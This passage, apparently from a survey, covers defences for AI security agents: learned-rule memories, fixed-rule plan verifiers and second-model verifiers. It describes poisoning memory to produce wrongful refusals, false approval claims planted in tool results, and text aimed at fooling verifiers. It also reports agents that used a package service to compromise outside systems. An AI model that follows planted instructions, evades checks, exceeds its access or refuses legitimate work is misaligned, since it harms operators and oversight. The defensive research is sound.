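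The experiment compared a clean memory, which held what SED had learned from one ordinary injection attack, with one that also contained the membership episode. Both were frozen before testing. The agent, running on the open model Nemotron, then attempted five legitimate requests to add or invite people, in ten separate runs.

The agent completed all 50 requests with the clean memory but only 18 with the added episode, and every run with that episode included at least one wrongful refusal. It still completed all the unrelated tasks, and the original kind of injection failed in all 60 trials, so the attack success rate alone would have made the defence look perfect.

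The size of the effect varied between batches of runs, even at temperature zero. The agent completed 36% of the legitimate requests in the first batch and 52% in a second batch of ten runs. One episode was enough to create the rule, and repeating it did not make the rule broader. When SED then processed harmless tasks, the completion rate recovered to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

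This attack works only if the agent follows the planted instruction, because otherwise SED has no harmful episode to learn from. Another open model, gpt-oss-120b, followed it and showed a similar but more variable effect. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted the injections. Using a more resistant model therefore also protects the learned rules, at least against the injections tested.

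Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways of corrupting SED, and all failed. They could not get planted text copied into a rule, crowd a useful rule out of the search results, or make SED merge its rules into an unsafe one. The judge ignored forged evidence of harm in all ten trials because it relied on the agent's actions. It also detected all three attempts to spread a harmful outcome across innocent-looking steps.

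### Bad rules without an attacker

SED can learn an overly broad rule from a harmless episode if the judge makes a mistake. Noor and Jiang call this self-poisoning. In their tests, the judge sometimes marked legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague to a channel or summarising a restricted channel for someone entitled to read it. They did not measure how often this happens.

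Le and colleagues had already seen a small effect of this kind. On a set of legitimate tasks, their agent scored 66.9% without learned rules. Its score fell to 64.7% with a fixed set of rules learned from attacks, and to 63.1% when SED kept learning during the tasks. Some tasks involved steps that would be harmful in other circumstances, so the judge labeled them harmful and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks.

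Security work involves many such steps. Isolating a server takes it offline, and collecting evidence can mean copying private data. If the judge marked a justified isolation at the retailer as harmful, SED might write a rule against isolating servers. The agent would then be too cautious and omit an action that the retailer's first rule requires.

### Testing a new rule before saving it

Noor and Jiang tested two ways to prevent overly broad rules. The first shows the model writing the rule a matching legitimate example alongside the attack. They took the idea from *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose defence stores the conditions for blocking a request together with those for allowing a similar harmless one.

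The second is a gate that tests each proposed rule on legitimate cases before SED saves it:

1. A model writes eight legitimate requests involving the same type of action. It works from the proposed rule and the attack, and never sees the requests used in the evaluation.
2. Ordinary code checks whether the rule restricts an action such as inviting someone without considering who asked for it. A model also checks whether the rule would block any of the eight requests. If either check finds a problem, the gate treats the rule as too broad.
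3. The gate sends a broad rule back for rewriting, at most twice. The new version must still cover the original attack but make an exception for legitimate requests.
4. The gate accepts the new version if it passes the tests and still detects the attack. If no version does both, the gate keeps the narrowest one that detects the attack and logs the case.

These figures are the shares of legitimate requests that the agents completed. For gpt-oss-120b, they cover only the two request types it could reliably complete with a clean memory.

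| SED's memory | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no fix | 52% | 44% |
| Poisoned, with a matching legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| Poisoned, with the gate | 88% | 60% |
| Clean | 100% | 100% |

The original injection never succeeded with either fix in place. The sample is too small to show that one fix is better than the other, and which one scored higher differs between the models. The gate is more practical because nobody has to supply an example by hand. It also covered more variations. With the gate, Nemotron could add several people at once in eight of ten runs, compared with three of ten when SED had a single legitimate example.

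In the Nemotron runs, the gate narrowed nine rules, left 15 unchanged because they were already narrow enough, and failed to fix one. The agents refused some legitimate requests even when the rule contained the right exception, so the organisation has to test how the agent behaves with the rule in its prompt as well as testing the rule's text.

For a security agent, the test cases should include past incidents in which the policy required action. At the retailer, a new rule would fail if it stopped the agent from isolating a server where an intruder was running commands. The gate's fallback, which is to keep an overly broad rule and log the fact, may be tolerable for channel invitations, but the retailer should hold such a rule back until a person reviews it.

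### Keeping binding policy out of retrieval

The safer design keeps binding policy in versioned files and uses retrieval only for evidence. At the retailer, the three rules would be in a file that only named staff could change, and a second person would review each change. The verifier would load the whole file, so no search could miss a rule, and would record the file's version with every decision. If a bad change got through, staff could restore the previous version and find the decisions made under the faulty one.

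The agent could still retrieve playbooks, old tickets and notes on past cases as background for its plans. For example, a note that the duty manager approved a similar restore last month might be useful, but it would not count as approval for the current one. Rules learned from attacks would start as proposals and enter the file only after passing the gate and a human review.

This arrangement makes the policy slower to change. Roy and colleagues argue for retrieval partly because a new rule in the collection can affect later decisions without changes to the agents' code. Fixed rules cover only conditions someone has written down, and staff have to write, test and release each addition. But with retrieval, anyone who can write to the collection can change the policy immediately.

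Le and colleagues sent a long series of harmful requests to an agent running on GLM-5.2, using an attacker who adapted to the agent's answers. The attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% when the SED defence stopped learning after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when it kept learning. Freezing the rules kept most of the benefit but let through four more attacks in every hundred than continued learning did. Regular reviews of proposed rules could recover some of that difference.

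The delay applies only to changes in what the policy permits or requires. If a new threat report lists a hostile address, the retailer's agent can retrieve the report and propose blocking the address the same day, because the policy already allows blocking. If the response needs an action that the policy forbids, the agent has to wait until someone changes the file. The retailer can shorten that wait by letting two named managers approve a rule that expires after a day.

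## Checking proposals with fixed rules

A deterministic verifier can limit the harm from planted text without detecting it. The protection depends on what the rules cover and where the verifier gets its facts.

### The reference monitor

Such a verifier is modeled on the reference monitor, the operating-system component that checks every request. James Anderson described it in a 1972 study of computer security that papers on agents, such as *PolicyGuide* (2026), still cite. The untrusted program must be unable to bypass or alter the monitor, and the monitor must be small enough for people to check thoroughly.

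Agents need fixed-rule checks because many tools do not check policy themselves. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that in two widely used tests of customer-service agents, some tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. The policy exists only in a document given to the model. If the model overlooks a rule, the forbidden action succeeds and no tool reports an error.

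Bypasses are easy to miss. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an incident at OpenAI in which agents were being evaluated with some safeguards switched off. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, and that service could send requests to outside addresses for them. Without direction from an outside attacker, the agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The retailer would have a similar gap if its agent also had a general tool for running scripts, because a script could start a restore that never appeared in a plan.

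The agent must not be able to alter the verifier's code, its rule file, the approval records or the machine that runs it. Security engineers call the parts that must work correctly the trusted computing base, and they keep it small so that there is less to check and less to attack. Even a flawless verifier enforces only the policy it has. Whether a policy expresses what the organisation intended is an open research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

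### How SOCpilot repairs a plan

SOCpilot is the plan verifier on which the retailer's rules are modelled. It works with a catalogue of five actions and four rules:

| Action | Needs approval | Other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | No | None |
| Isolate host | Yes | The plan must include it if telemetry shows a reverse shell |
| Reset administrator passwords | No | None |
| Block outside address | No | None |
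| Restore host | Yes | Evidence collection must come first |

A reverse shell is a connection that a compromised machine opens to an attacker, who can then run commands on the machine. The connection in the retailer's web server alert is an example.

The agent submits a plan as a list of action names. The software drops and logs any name outside the catalogue, and the verifier then goes through the list in three passes:

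1. **Mandatory actions.** If the telemetry matches a rule's condition and the plan lacks the required action, the verifier adds it.
2. **Order.** If an action needs another one before it, the verifier adds the missing step in front. It repeats this until the whole list is in order. Rules that require two actions each to come before the other would make this impossible, so the verifier rejects such a set of rules at the start.
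3. **Approval.** The verifier looks for recorded approval of each approval-gated action and removes any action without it. In an alternative mode, it keeps the action and marks it for a person to decide.

Suppose the plan contains only "restore host", nobody has approved it, and the telemetry shows no reverse shell. The first pass changes nothing. The second inserts "collect evidence" before the restore and records an ordering violation. The third removes the restore because it lacks approval and records an approval violation. The analyst receives a plan with one action, "collect evidence", and a log of both repairs. Running the verifier again on that plan would change nothing.

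The order of the passes can cause a problem at a SOC where isolation needs approval. If the telemetry shows a reverse shell and the plan lacks isolation, the first pass adds it. The third pass would apparently remove it unless someone had already approved it, leaving the attacker connected. The alternative mode avoids this because the analyst still sees the isolation and can seek approval. The retailer's isolations need no approval, so it does not have this problem.

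### Results on 200 real incidents

Barbieri and colleagues tested SOCpilot on 200 closed incidents for which they had records of the analysts' actions. Two models each wrote two plans per incident, one with the rules in the prompt and one without, for 800 plans.

| Model | Rules in prompt | Plans that broke a rule | Analysts' actions that the plan included | Planned actions that analysts also took, before and after the verifier |
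|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 36% | 76% | 83%, 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 87% | 76% | 67%, 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 54% | 81% | 81%, 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 47% | 74% | 81%, 97% |

These figures show that the two models responded in opposite ways to policy text in the prompt. The experiment does not explain why, but the difference means that a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

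The verifier changed 56% of the plans. It removed 466 unapproved actions (431 restores and 35 isolations). In three reruns of the whole test, it changed between 54.9% and 56.1% of the plans.

The verifier removed no action that the analysts had also taken, but this is weak evidence that it does no harm, because the set-up almost guaranteed the result. The released data contain no approval logs, so Barbieri and colleagues inferred approvals from the mapping that translated the analysts' recorded tasks into catalogue actions. An isolation that analysts had carried out therefore counted as approved, which is also why the analysts' own plans broke no rules.

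The mapping showed no restores by analysts, so removing restores could not reduce the overlap. It showed isolations in 191 incidents. For the other nine, the models wrote 36 plans, from which the verifier removed 35 isolations. The verifier therefore seems to have removed an approval-gated action only where the analysts had not taken it.

The mandatory and ordering rules never fired because none of the 200 incidents contained the reverse-shell pattern and no plan put a restore before evidence collection. Barbieri and colleagues ran a separate check with 14 possible actions and 18 rules. In that check, 17 of the rules applied to at least one incident, and the verifier used every type of repair. The check shows that the code can add missing steps, but not how often a model's plans would need this repair.

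### PocketAgents and the final report

SOCpilot's rules check actions but not their targets. A later system, described in *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026), checks both. Its agents investigate an alert and can trigger a defensive action without a person reading the plan first. Each agent consists of three files: a prompt, a description of the local network, and a manifest that lists the actions the agent may request and the fields its report must contain.

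When a sensor raises an alert, the software gives a language model limited, read-only access to telemetry. The model investigates and writes a report. Before any action takes place, three conditions should hold:

1. The report has the right format and every required field.
2. The manifest allows the requested action.
3. The target appears in telemetry that the model retrieved during this investigation.

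The software enforces only the first two. The researchers checked the third after each trial, using the recorded queries. To enforce it live, the software would also have to recognise when different names refer to the same machine or user.

They ran 18 trials of a simulated attack on a small company network, using three models. One agent looked for signs that an attacker was controlling a machine remotely, and the other looked for data leaving the network. Both could do only one thing, which was to block a network connection. The trials ended as follows:

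- In 13, the agent blocked the attacker's connection between 26 and 76 seconds after its first prompt, and no files left the network.
- In 4, the final report was missing or malformed, so the software took no action.
- In 1, a valid report concluded that the evidence did not confirm an attack.

In all five trials without a block, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. The strict format check therefore had a drawback, because a rejected report had the same effect as a missing one. Operators should treat a rejected report as an open alert. In one of the five trials, the model wrote eight well-formed reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer. The software was designed to ignore the earlier reports because the model might have changed its conclusion.

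GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, while the much older GPT-4o mini succeeded in two, so malformed reports may be rarer with current models. Every block hit the attacker's connection, so the third check would not have rejected any of them. But an attack was under way in every trial, so the trials did not measure how often the agents would block legitimate traffic when there is no attack.

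Neither study tested prompt injection. SOCpilot's 466 removals corrected the models' own mistakes, and PocketAgents explicitly excludes injection, compromised logs and malicious tool descriptions from its measurements. PocketAgents argues that a misled agent could still request only the actions in its manifest. That follows from the design, but an attacker could still try to cause any harm those actions can do.

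### Rules for individual tool calls

Other systems check each tool call as the agent makes it. One of them, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), has been tested against injection attacks. Its rules allow or forbid a tool depending on the details of the call. For example, a rule might allow messages only to one named colleague. Forbidding rules take priority, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows.

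A language model writes the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Hostile text could influence those proposals, so a solver (a program that decides questions of formal logic) compares the new policy with the old one. If the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows, the change takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate against a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%. On the ASB benchmark, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. In these tests, every policy change was approved automatically. When people reviewed the initial policy and each expansion of it on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of the changes were expansions that needed approval.

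Like VIGIL, Progent assumes that the request defining the task is trustworthy, so a policy that a model wrote from one of the retailer's alerts would be suspect. Progent also accepts fixed policies that generated policies cannot override, and the retailer's approval rule should be one of them. The requirement to isolate a compromised server cannot be written as a Progent rule, because these rules can allow or forbid a call but cannot require one.

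Each rule in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has a trigger, a condition and a response. The trigger can be a planned action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The response can be to stop, ask a person, have the model reconsider, or carry out a predefined action. In tests with a simulated household robot, handwritten rules prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, but the robot's completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

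*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a check of the plan with a check of each tool call. The agent writes its plan as a small program with branches for different outcomes. Before any tool runs, a proof checker tries to show that every branch obeys the rules. If the proof fails, the agent receives an explanation and can try again, up to eight times. A monitor then checks each call as the agent makes it. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to see what else it could do.

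Agents using Soteria broke no rules across 207 airline, retail and office tasks with four models. The best result from any other system compared was 93% of tasks without a violation. On the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% correctly and without a violation with Soteria, compared with 56% with the best alternative.

The monitor blocks calls under the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, which makes the result of zero violations less surprising. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Without the monitor, GPT-5.4 mini still broke a rule in a fifth of the airline tasks, even with a verified plan. The benchmarks measure performance on ordinary tasks, so these figures do not show how Soteria would perform against planted instructions.

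The alternative path matters because an agent whose call is blocked may find another way to break the policy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Only one study in the review measured this effect, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak.

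### An allowed action on the wrong target

Rules that cover only types of action don't check which system each action targets. Suppose the retailer has two compromised web servers, and planted text leads the agent to collect evidence from the first and restore the second. The duty manager has approved restoring the second server. A verifier that checks only action names passes the plan, because evidence collection comes before an approved restore. The restore then destroys the uncollected evidence on the second server.

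The ordering rule has to mention the host. In the notation that Soteria uses, it would be

$$
\forall r \in \mathrm{Restore}\;\; \exists e \in \mathrm{Collect}:\;\; e \prec r \;\land\; e.\mathrm{host} = r.\mathrm{host} \;\land\; e.\mathrm{succeeded}
$$

Every restore must follow a successful evidence collection for the same host. A check of the plan can confirm the order and the host. The retailer can learn whether the collection succeeded only during the response, so it needs a second check just before the restore.

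PocketAgents is meant to require that a target appear in telemetry, which helps against invented targets. This rule would not protect the company that processes the shop's card payments, because the web server contacts that company all day and its address is already in the telemetry.

The retailer can narrow this gap with more specific rules. One could forbid blocking any address on a list of essential suppliers. Another could require the blocked address to be the remote address in the connection that raised the alert, as recorded by the firewall rather than described in a log message. Blocking by address can still be too broad. In one PocketAgents trial, a single outside machine received both harmless monitoring data and the attacker's traffic on different ports, so blocking its address would have cut off the monitoring.

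A rate limit also helps. Each isolation may look justified on its own, but an agent that isolates every server in ten minutes has shut down the organization's operations. The verifier could allow two isolations an hour and send any further ones to a person.

These rules cover only the harms that someone thought of. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs, such as planted text that steers an agent from one valid option to another. For example, if the retailer's agent may isolate any server that raised an alert, planted text can still influence which one it isolates first. A fixed rule can limit the damage from such a choice but cannot supply the judgment it requires, which is one reason organisations add a second model as a reviewer.

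### False evidence of approval

An approval rule can't be more reliable than the record it uses. Even when the verifier reads the ticket system directly, it has to check whether the approval on file covers this particular restore.

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language that can tie an approval to one exact call. In the paper's example, an agent may send a report once a reviewer has approved it. If the agent later edits the report, the approval no longer applies. The approval also works only once, and the system uses it up before the tool runs, so retrying after a failed attempt requires a new approval.

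For the retailer, each approval would name the host, the backup and the incident. If a restore failed halfway, the agent would have to ask again, which could be inconvenient in the middle of the night. But if the agent could retry without limit, one approval could cover several restores, including one after the intruder had returned.

Agenra's core has computer-checked proofs, but they do not cover whether the records are true. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of a compromised address directory, which would lead the monitor to approve a message to the wrong person while following its rules correctly. The monitor also cannot check whether a reviewer judged well. If planted text persuades the agent that a restore is urgent, and the duty manager approves it because of the agent's summary, the approval is real and the verifier will accept it. Showing that an approval record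 is authentic requires other methods, such as digital signatures.

### Required actions that the agent leaves out

Even without an attack, the models in the SOCpilot data left out many steps that analysts had taken. The mapping shows that analysts reset administrator passwords in 191 incidents. The models wrote four plans for each of these incidents, 764 in total, and left the reset out of 515. They also left out 43 isolations that analysts had carried out. Some of these steps may have been unnecessary, but the verifier could not have added any of them, because no rule required a password reset and the rule requiring isolation never applied.

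Rules that forbid actions, set their order or require approval apply when the agent proposes an action. Only a rule that makes an action mandatory can detect a missing step. Such a rule needs a condition, the required action and the point by which it must happen.

If a rule makes isolating a server mandatory, its condition has to come from telemetry rather than the agent's conclusions. It should use fields that the organisation's own sensors fill in. Otherwise, anyone who can write a convincing log entry can trigger the rule and take a server offline.

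It is difficult to decide how broad the condition should be. SOCpilot's rule applies only if the event is a command execution and the command contains text typical of a reverse shell. Barbieri and colleagues kept it narrow so that administrators' ordinary commands would not count as intrusions, and as a result it matched none of the 200 incidents. The retailer could use a narrow condition to require isolation and a broader one to require only an analyst's review.

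The retailer's first rule also has to run when the agent writes no plan, so the retailer should apply it to every alert the agent handles, including those it dismisses. The retailer should also keep each alert open until every required action is complete.

Two of the systems already have mechanisms that could catch a missing step. AgentSpec can check a condition when the agent finishes and then carry out a predefined action, so it could isolate a server that the agent had left connected, though Wang and colleagues did not test this use. Soteria checks for required follow-up steps both in the plan and at the end of the task. In one of its benchmarks, an agent that writes a file must later read it back to confirm the result. A filter that inspects only the next call cannot enforce this rule because no single call breaks it.

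A security response also needs a deadline, because a rule that requires action "before the task ends" could allow hours of delay. The retailer might require isolation within five minutes of the first matching event. If network records show the server still communicating after that deadline, ordinary code can isolate it or call an analyst.

### Writing and changing the rules

Someone has to translate the organisation's policy into rules that code can apply. For Soteria, the researchers spent a few hours on this for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24 to 41 rules. A language model wrote the first draft, which the researchers corrected by going through the policy clause by clause.

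Skipping the human review would be risky. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, models kept the correct meaning only 25% to 34% of the time when translating plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for AgentSpec caught 87% of risky code but prevented traffic violations in only five of eight driving scenarios.

*NOMOS* (2026) concludes that rules a model has extracted from a policy document are not safe to enforce mechanically. Most of the defects it found fell into a few recurring types, which simple code could detect from the rule and the tool definitions. Another type was visible only in recordings of the agent at work.

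Handwritten rules have gaps too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantees of an earlier version of Progent depended on people writing a correct and complete policy.

Widening a permission can block legitimate work. Suppose the retailer's approvals form a list that the verifier searches from the top. The first entry allows one restore of server B, and the second allows one restore of server A. The agent can restore A and then B. If someone widens the first entry to cover either server, the verifier uses up that entry when the agent restores A. The remaining entry then allows the agent to restore A again, but not B. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues use a similar example to show why adding a permission can both stop a valid task and allow a forbidden one.

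Their software compares the old and new permissions to prove that every sequence of calls that worked before will still work. On 51 test changes, it approved all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that did not. Its approval does not show that the new policy is safe, since raising a limit from one restore to two preserves all existing work but also allows a second restore. The retailer would also need a set of plans that the verifier must refuse, and would run both checks before releasing each change.

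## Using a second language model as verifier

Some conditions in a policy depend on what people said, what they meant or whether an action is justified. Suppose an analyst tells the retailer's agent to "clean up" the web server, and the agent proposes blocking a wide range of outside addresses. Fixed rules can check those addresses against a list of suppliers, but not whether the analyst's request covers a block that wide or whether the plan's reasons follow from the evidence. A second language model can judge both because it interprets prose, but that also lets an attacker's text influence it.

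### Conditions that depend on a conversation

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, sorted the 43 requirements in an airline's customer-service policy by what a verifier needs in order to check them:

- 14 need only the proposed tool call, such as the limit of five passengers per booking.
- 10 also need the result of a lookup, such as whether a flight has already left.
- 19 depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to the full list of changes.

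Ordinary code could check 24 of these if it ran the lookups itself. The other 19 require interpreting what people wrote.

Better rules can't make up for a missing conversation. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* the conversation and earlier tool results, and *p* the probability, given both, that the call complies with the policy. Kang and colleagues show that if a verifier sees only *A* and estimates this probability, its expected squared error is at least

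$$
\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid A)]
$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the extra error from leaving the history out, which is zero only if the history never affects whether a given call complies. A booking made after the customer agreed can produce the same tool call as one made without asking, so a verifier that sees only the call must get one of them wrong.

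An organisation can sometimes avoid the problem by recording the answer in a form that code can read. Code can check the retailer's third rule without a model because the ticket system has a field for the duty manager's approval.

### How PolicyGuard checks a call

PolicyGuard, published in June 2026, places a second model between the agent and its tools. Calls that only read data go straight through. When the agent proposes a call that would change something, the system takes these steps:

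1. It gives the verifier the proposed call, the full policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation so far, including tool results. It shortens any message longer than 1,500 characters.
2. The verifier marks each item on the checklist as met or not met. The policy text has the final word, so an unmet item does not force a block if the policy doesn't require it in that case.
3. The verifier passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it also writes a short remedy, for example that the agent still has to offer insurance and get the customer's confirmation.
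4. After a block, the agent reads the remedy and tries again. The blocked call never reaches the tool.

A language model writes the checklists once, from the policy. Kang and colleagues compared the airline checklists with the policy's 43 requirements by hand. The checklists covered 34 exactly and 8 partly, and missed 1. Keeping the policy text in the verifier's prompt limits the harm from such gaps.

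PolicyGuard was tested on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Of the 50 airline tasks, 24 required the agent to refuse a request and 26 required it to change something. The agent attempted each task four times, and a task counted as passed only if all four attempts succeeded. The same model acted as both agent and verifier.

| Model | Tasks passed, without and with PolicyGuard | Correct refusals (of 24) | Correct changes (of 26) |
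|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46%, 58% | 18, 24 | 5, 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72%, 78% | 23, 24 | 13, 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48%, 60% | 18, 24 | 6, 6 |

The share of tasks passed rose by 12, 6 and 12 percentage points. For GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the whole gain came from refusals, while two of the three extra tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed were changes. PolicyGuard added only one pass among the benchmark's 114 retail tasks and one among its 114 telecom tasks. Kang and colleagues tested only customer service, not security operations, where an agent has to act on evidence that attackers can influence.

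They also removed the conversation from the verifier's input, using a version of PolicyGuard without the checklist. None of the 104 attempts at tasks that required a change succeeded, compared with 26% when the verifier could read the conversation. Without the conversation, the verifier could not tell that a customer had agreed to anything. It still handled 99% of the attempts at refusal tasks correctly, so a test made up only of forbidden requests would not have revealed the failure.

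The full version of the verifier sometimes relied too heavily on the agent's claims. In one case, it accepted the claim that a gift card covered a fare difference, but the booking system then rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low.

### False approvals in messages and tool results

Kang and colleagues tried three kinds of false claim on the 24 refusal tasks, with GPT 5.4 as agent and verifier. These are the numbers of tasks in which all four attempts ended correctly:

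| False claim | Where it appeared | No verifier | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18 | 24 |
| A supervisor had approved the request | User's messages | 18 | 21 |
| The user had already completed the required steps | User's messages | 17 | 23 |
| An administrator had approved the action in advance | Results of two lookup tools | 16 | 22 |

The verifier's prompt includes a rule to trust only values confirmed by tool results, and Kang and colleagues credit this rule for the resistance to users' false claims. The rule doesn't cover false claims inside a tool result. When they planted such claims, a change still went through in 11 of 96 attempts without the verifier and in 2 of 96 with it. They examined those two cases and found that the planted text caused neither. But they warn that the resistance to planted claims is specific to the wording they tested, because the rule does not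 distinguish structured fields from free text within a tool result.

This gap matters more in a SOC because an airline's lookup tools mostly return the airline's own records, while a log search can return text that attackers wrote. If an intruder's web request contains a false claim that someone approved the maintenance, the log shows only that the server received the claim. A verifier that accepts all tool output as true could treat the approval as confirmed.

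Kang and colleagues recommend passing structured data separately, marking free text as untrusted, and blocking the call when a field's authority is unclear. The retailer would put visitor-supplied text in a separate section of the verifier's input, where nothing could count as approval. It would also have to change how PolicyGuard shortens long messages, since log search results can easily exceed 1,500 characters and the cut might remove the entry that matters.

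A user who persists is harder to resist than one who makes a single false claim. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested PolicyGuard and a set of fixed checks against simulated users who changed their story whenever the agent refused. The two defences reduced the failure rate by only 8% to 9% on average across six models. Outsiders can't normally talk to the retailer's agent, but one who can keep adding messages to a ticket may be able to apply similar pressure.

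### How ActGuard isolates the evidence

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, use a model-based verifier against indirect prompt injection. Their system, published in September 2026, finds the passages most likely to have caused a proposed action and has the verifier judge only those:

1. Whenever the agent proposes an action, it also predicts one to three tools that it will probably need next.
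2. If the next call uses a tool outside that prediction, the software finds the five short passages in earlier tool results that are most closely related to the call. It then estimates how far each one pushed the agent towards the unexpected tool.
3. If the tool was expected, the software looks for the passages that the call's details, such as an address or a command, came from. An attacker may leave the choice of tool alone and change only its target.
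4. The verifier decides whether these passages or their immediate neighbours contain injected instructions. It also receives the user's request, the proposed call and the earlier tool results, but it treats those results as untrusted background.
5. If the verifier finds an injected instruction, the software masks only that passage. The agent then chooses its action again, and the software repeats the check.

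The estimate for an unexpected tool compares two probabilities. Let *f* be the tool that the agent chose, *g* the most plausible of the tools it had predicted, *H* the request and history, and *H \ s* the same text with passage *s* masked. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of tool names, the score is

$$
\Delta(s) = \log\frac{P(f \mid H)}{P(f \mid H \setminus s)} - \log\frac{P(g \mid H)}{P(g \mid H \setminus s)}
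$$

A small language model supplies the probabilities. A positive score means the passage favoured the unexpected tool over the predicted one, and the software sends such passages to the verifier.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection attempts, ActGuard cut the attack success rate against a GPT-4o mini agent from 51.1% to 2.1%. It also raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 35.4% to 47.5%. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash was already fairly resistant. ActGuard cut the attack success rate against it from 5.4% to zero, but the share of tasks it completed under attack fell from 67.7% to 57.5%.

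### Text addressed to the verifier

An attacker who knows about the verifier can try to influence it directly. Wang and colleagues tested this by including text addressed to the verifier in the planted instructions. With GPT-5 mini as verifier, the attack success rate was 2.14% for ordinary injections and 1.55% for those that also addressed the verifier. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it was 2.32% for both. The share of injected passages that the verifiers caught did not fall either.

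Wang and colleagues explain that the text reached the verifier inside a passage marked for inspection, so the verifier treated it as data. Attackers have repeatedly got past this kind of labelling in other systems. The experiment used only one template, which nobody had tuned against these verifiers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a stronger attack on model judges that reduced the detection of unsafe text by an average of 12% across ten models. The survey also reports a case in which detection by one judge fell from 71.9% to 3.5%.

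ActGuard's verifier also looks for instructions and is prompted not to flag plain facts or normal steps in the user's task. A log entry that falsely describes an intrusion as approved maintenance contains no instruction, so it would probably pass.

*SIEVE* (2025), another defence in which a model reviews suspicious actions, had a similar weakness. In all 19 successful attacks, the user had told the agent to follow an outside source, such as an email or a workflow, and the attacker had replaced that source's entire contents. The reviewing model had no authenticated original to compare against, so the attacker's instructions looked like ones the user had authorised. A retailer's agent told to follow a poisoned runbook would be vulnerable to the same attack.

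PolicyGuard and ActGuard, like VIGIL, check only proposed calls, so they can't detect when an agent fails to act. Kang and colleagues suggest that operators who need wider coverage run the verifier at every turn, which costs more. The retailer could also run it whenever the agent dismisses an alert.

### How much context to give the verifier

A verifier usually needs context to judge an action, but the more it sees, the more of the attacker's text it is likely to read. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeJudge*, studied this trade-off in agents that carry out authorised hacking tests. Professional testers labelled 4,897 tool calls, of which 7.7% went beyond what the client had allowed. Eight models then judged the calls at five levels of context:

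1. the general policy and the proposed call;
2. the user's request as well;
3. earlier tool calls as well;
4. summaries of the tool results as well;
5. the full record, including the agent's reasoning.

The judges caught almost no violations when given only the general policy, because the limits of each test were in the user's request. Adding the request exposes the judge to little hostile text, because the operator writes the request. Tool results are riskier because they come from the systems under test. The best judge had an F1 score of 0.66, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of objections that were correct. Human experts scored 0.78.

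Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a verifier that receives the user's messages and the coding agent's tool calls. Anthropic deliberately withholds tool results, because hostile text enters through them, and the agent's own explanations, because they might persuade the verifier to approve a bad action. As a result, the verifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the verifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented.

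This verifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the verifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated a vague request or an earlier approval as consent. It performed worse on these cases when it was shown the tool results and the agent's explanations. When shown only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

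Other tests found that more context can make a verifier less accurate. In *StepShield* (2026), a model judge caught 58% of rogue behaviour when it saw only the current step, 62% with the five previous steps added, and 60% with the whole history. In *ToolRosetta* (2026), hiding the agent's reasoning reduced false blocks by 3.2 percentage points with Claude as the verifier but increased them by 3.6 points with Llama. Operators therefore have to test each choice of context with the model they will use as the verifier.

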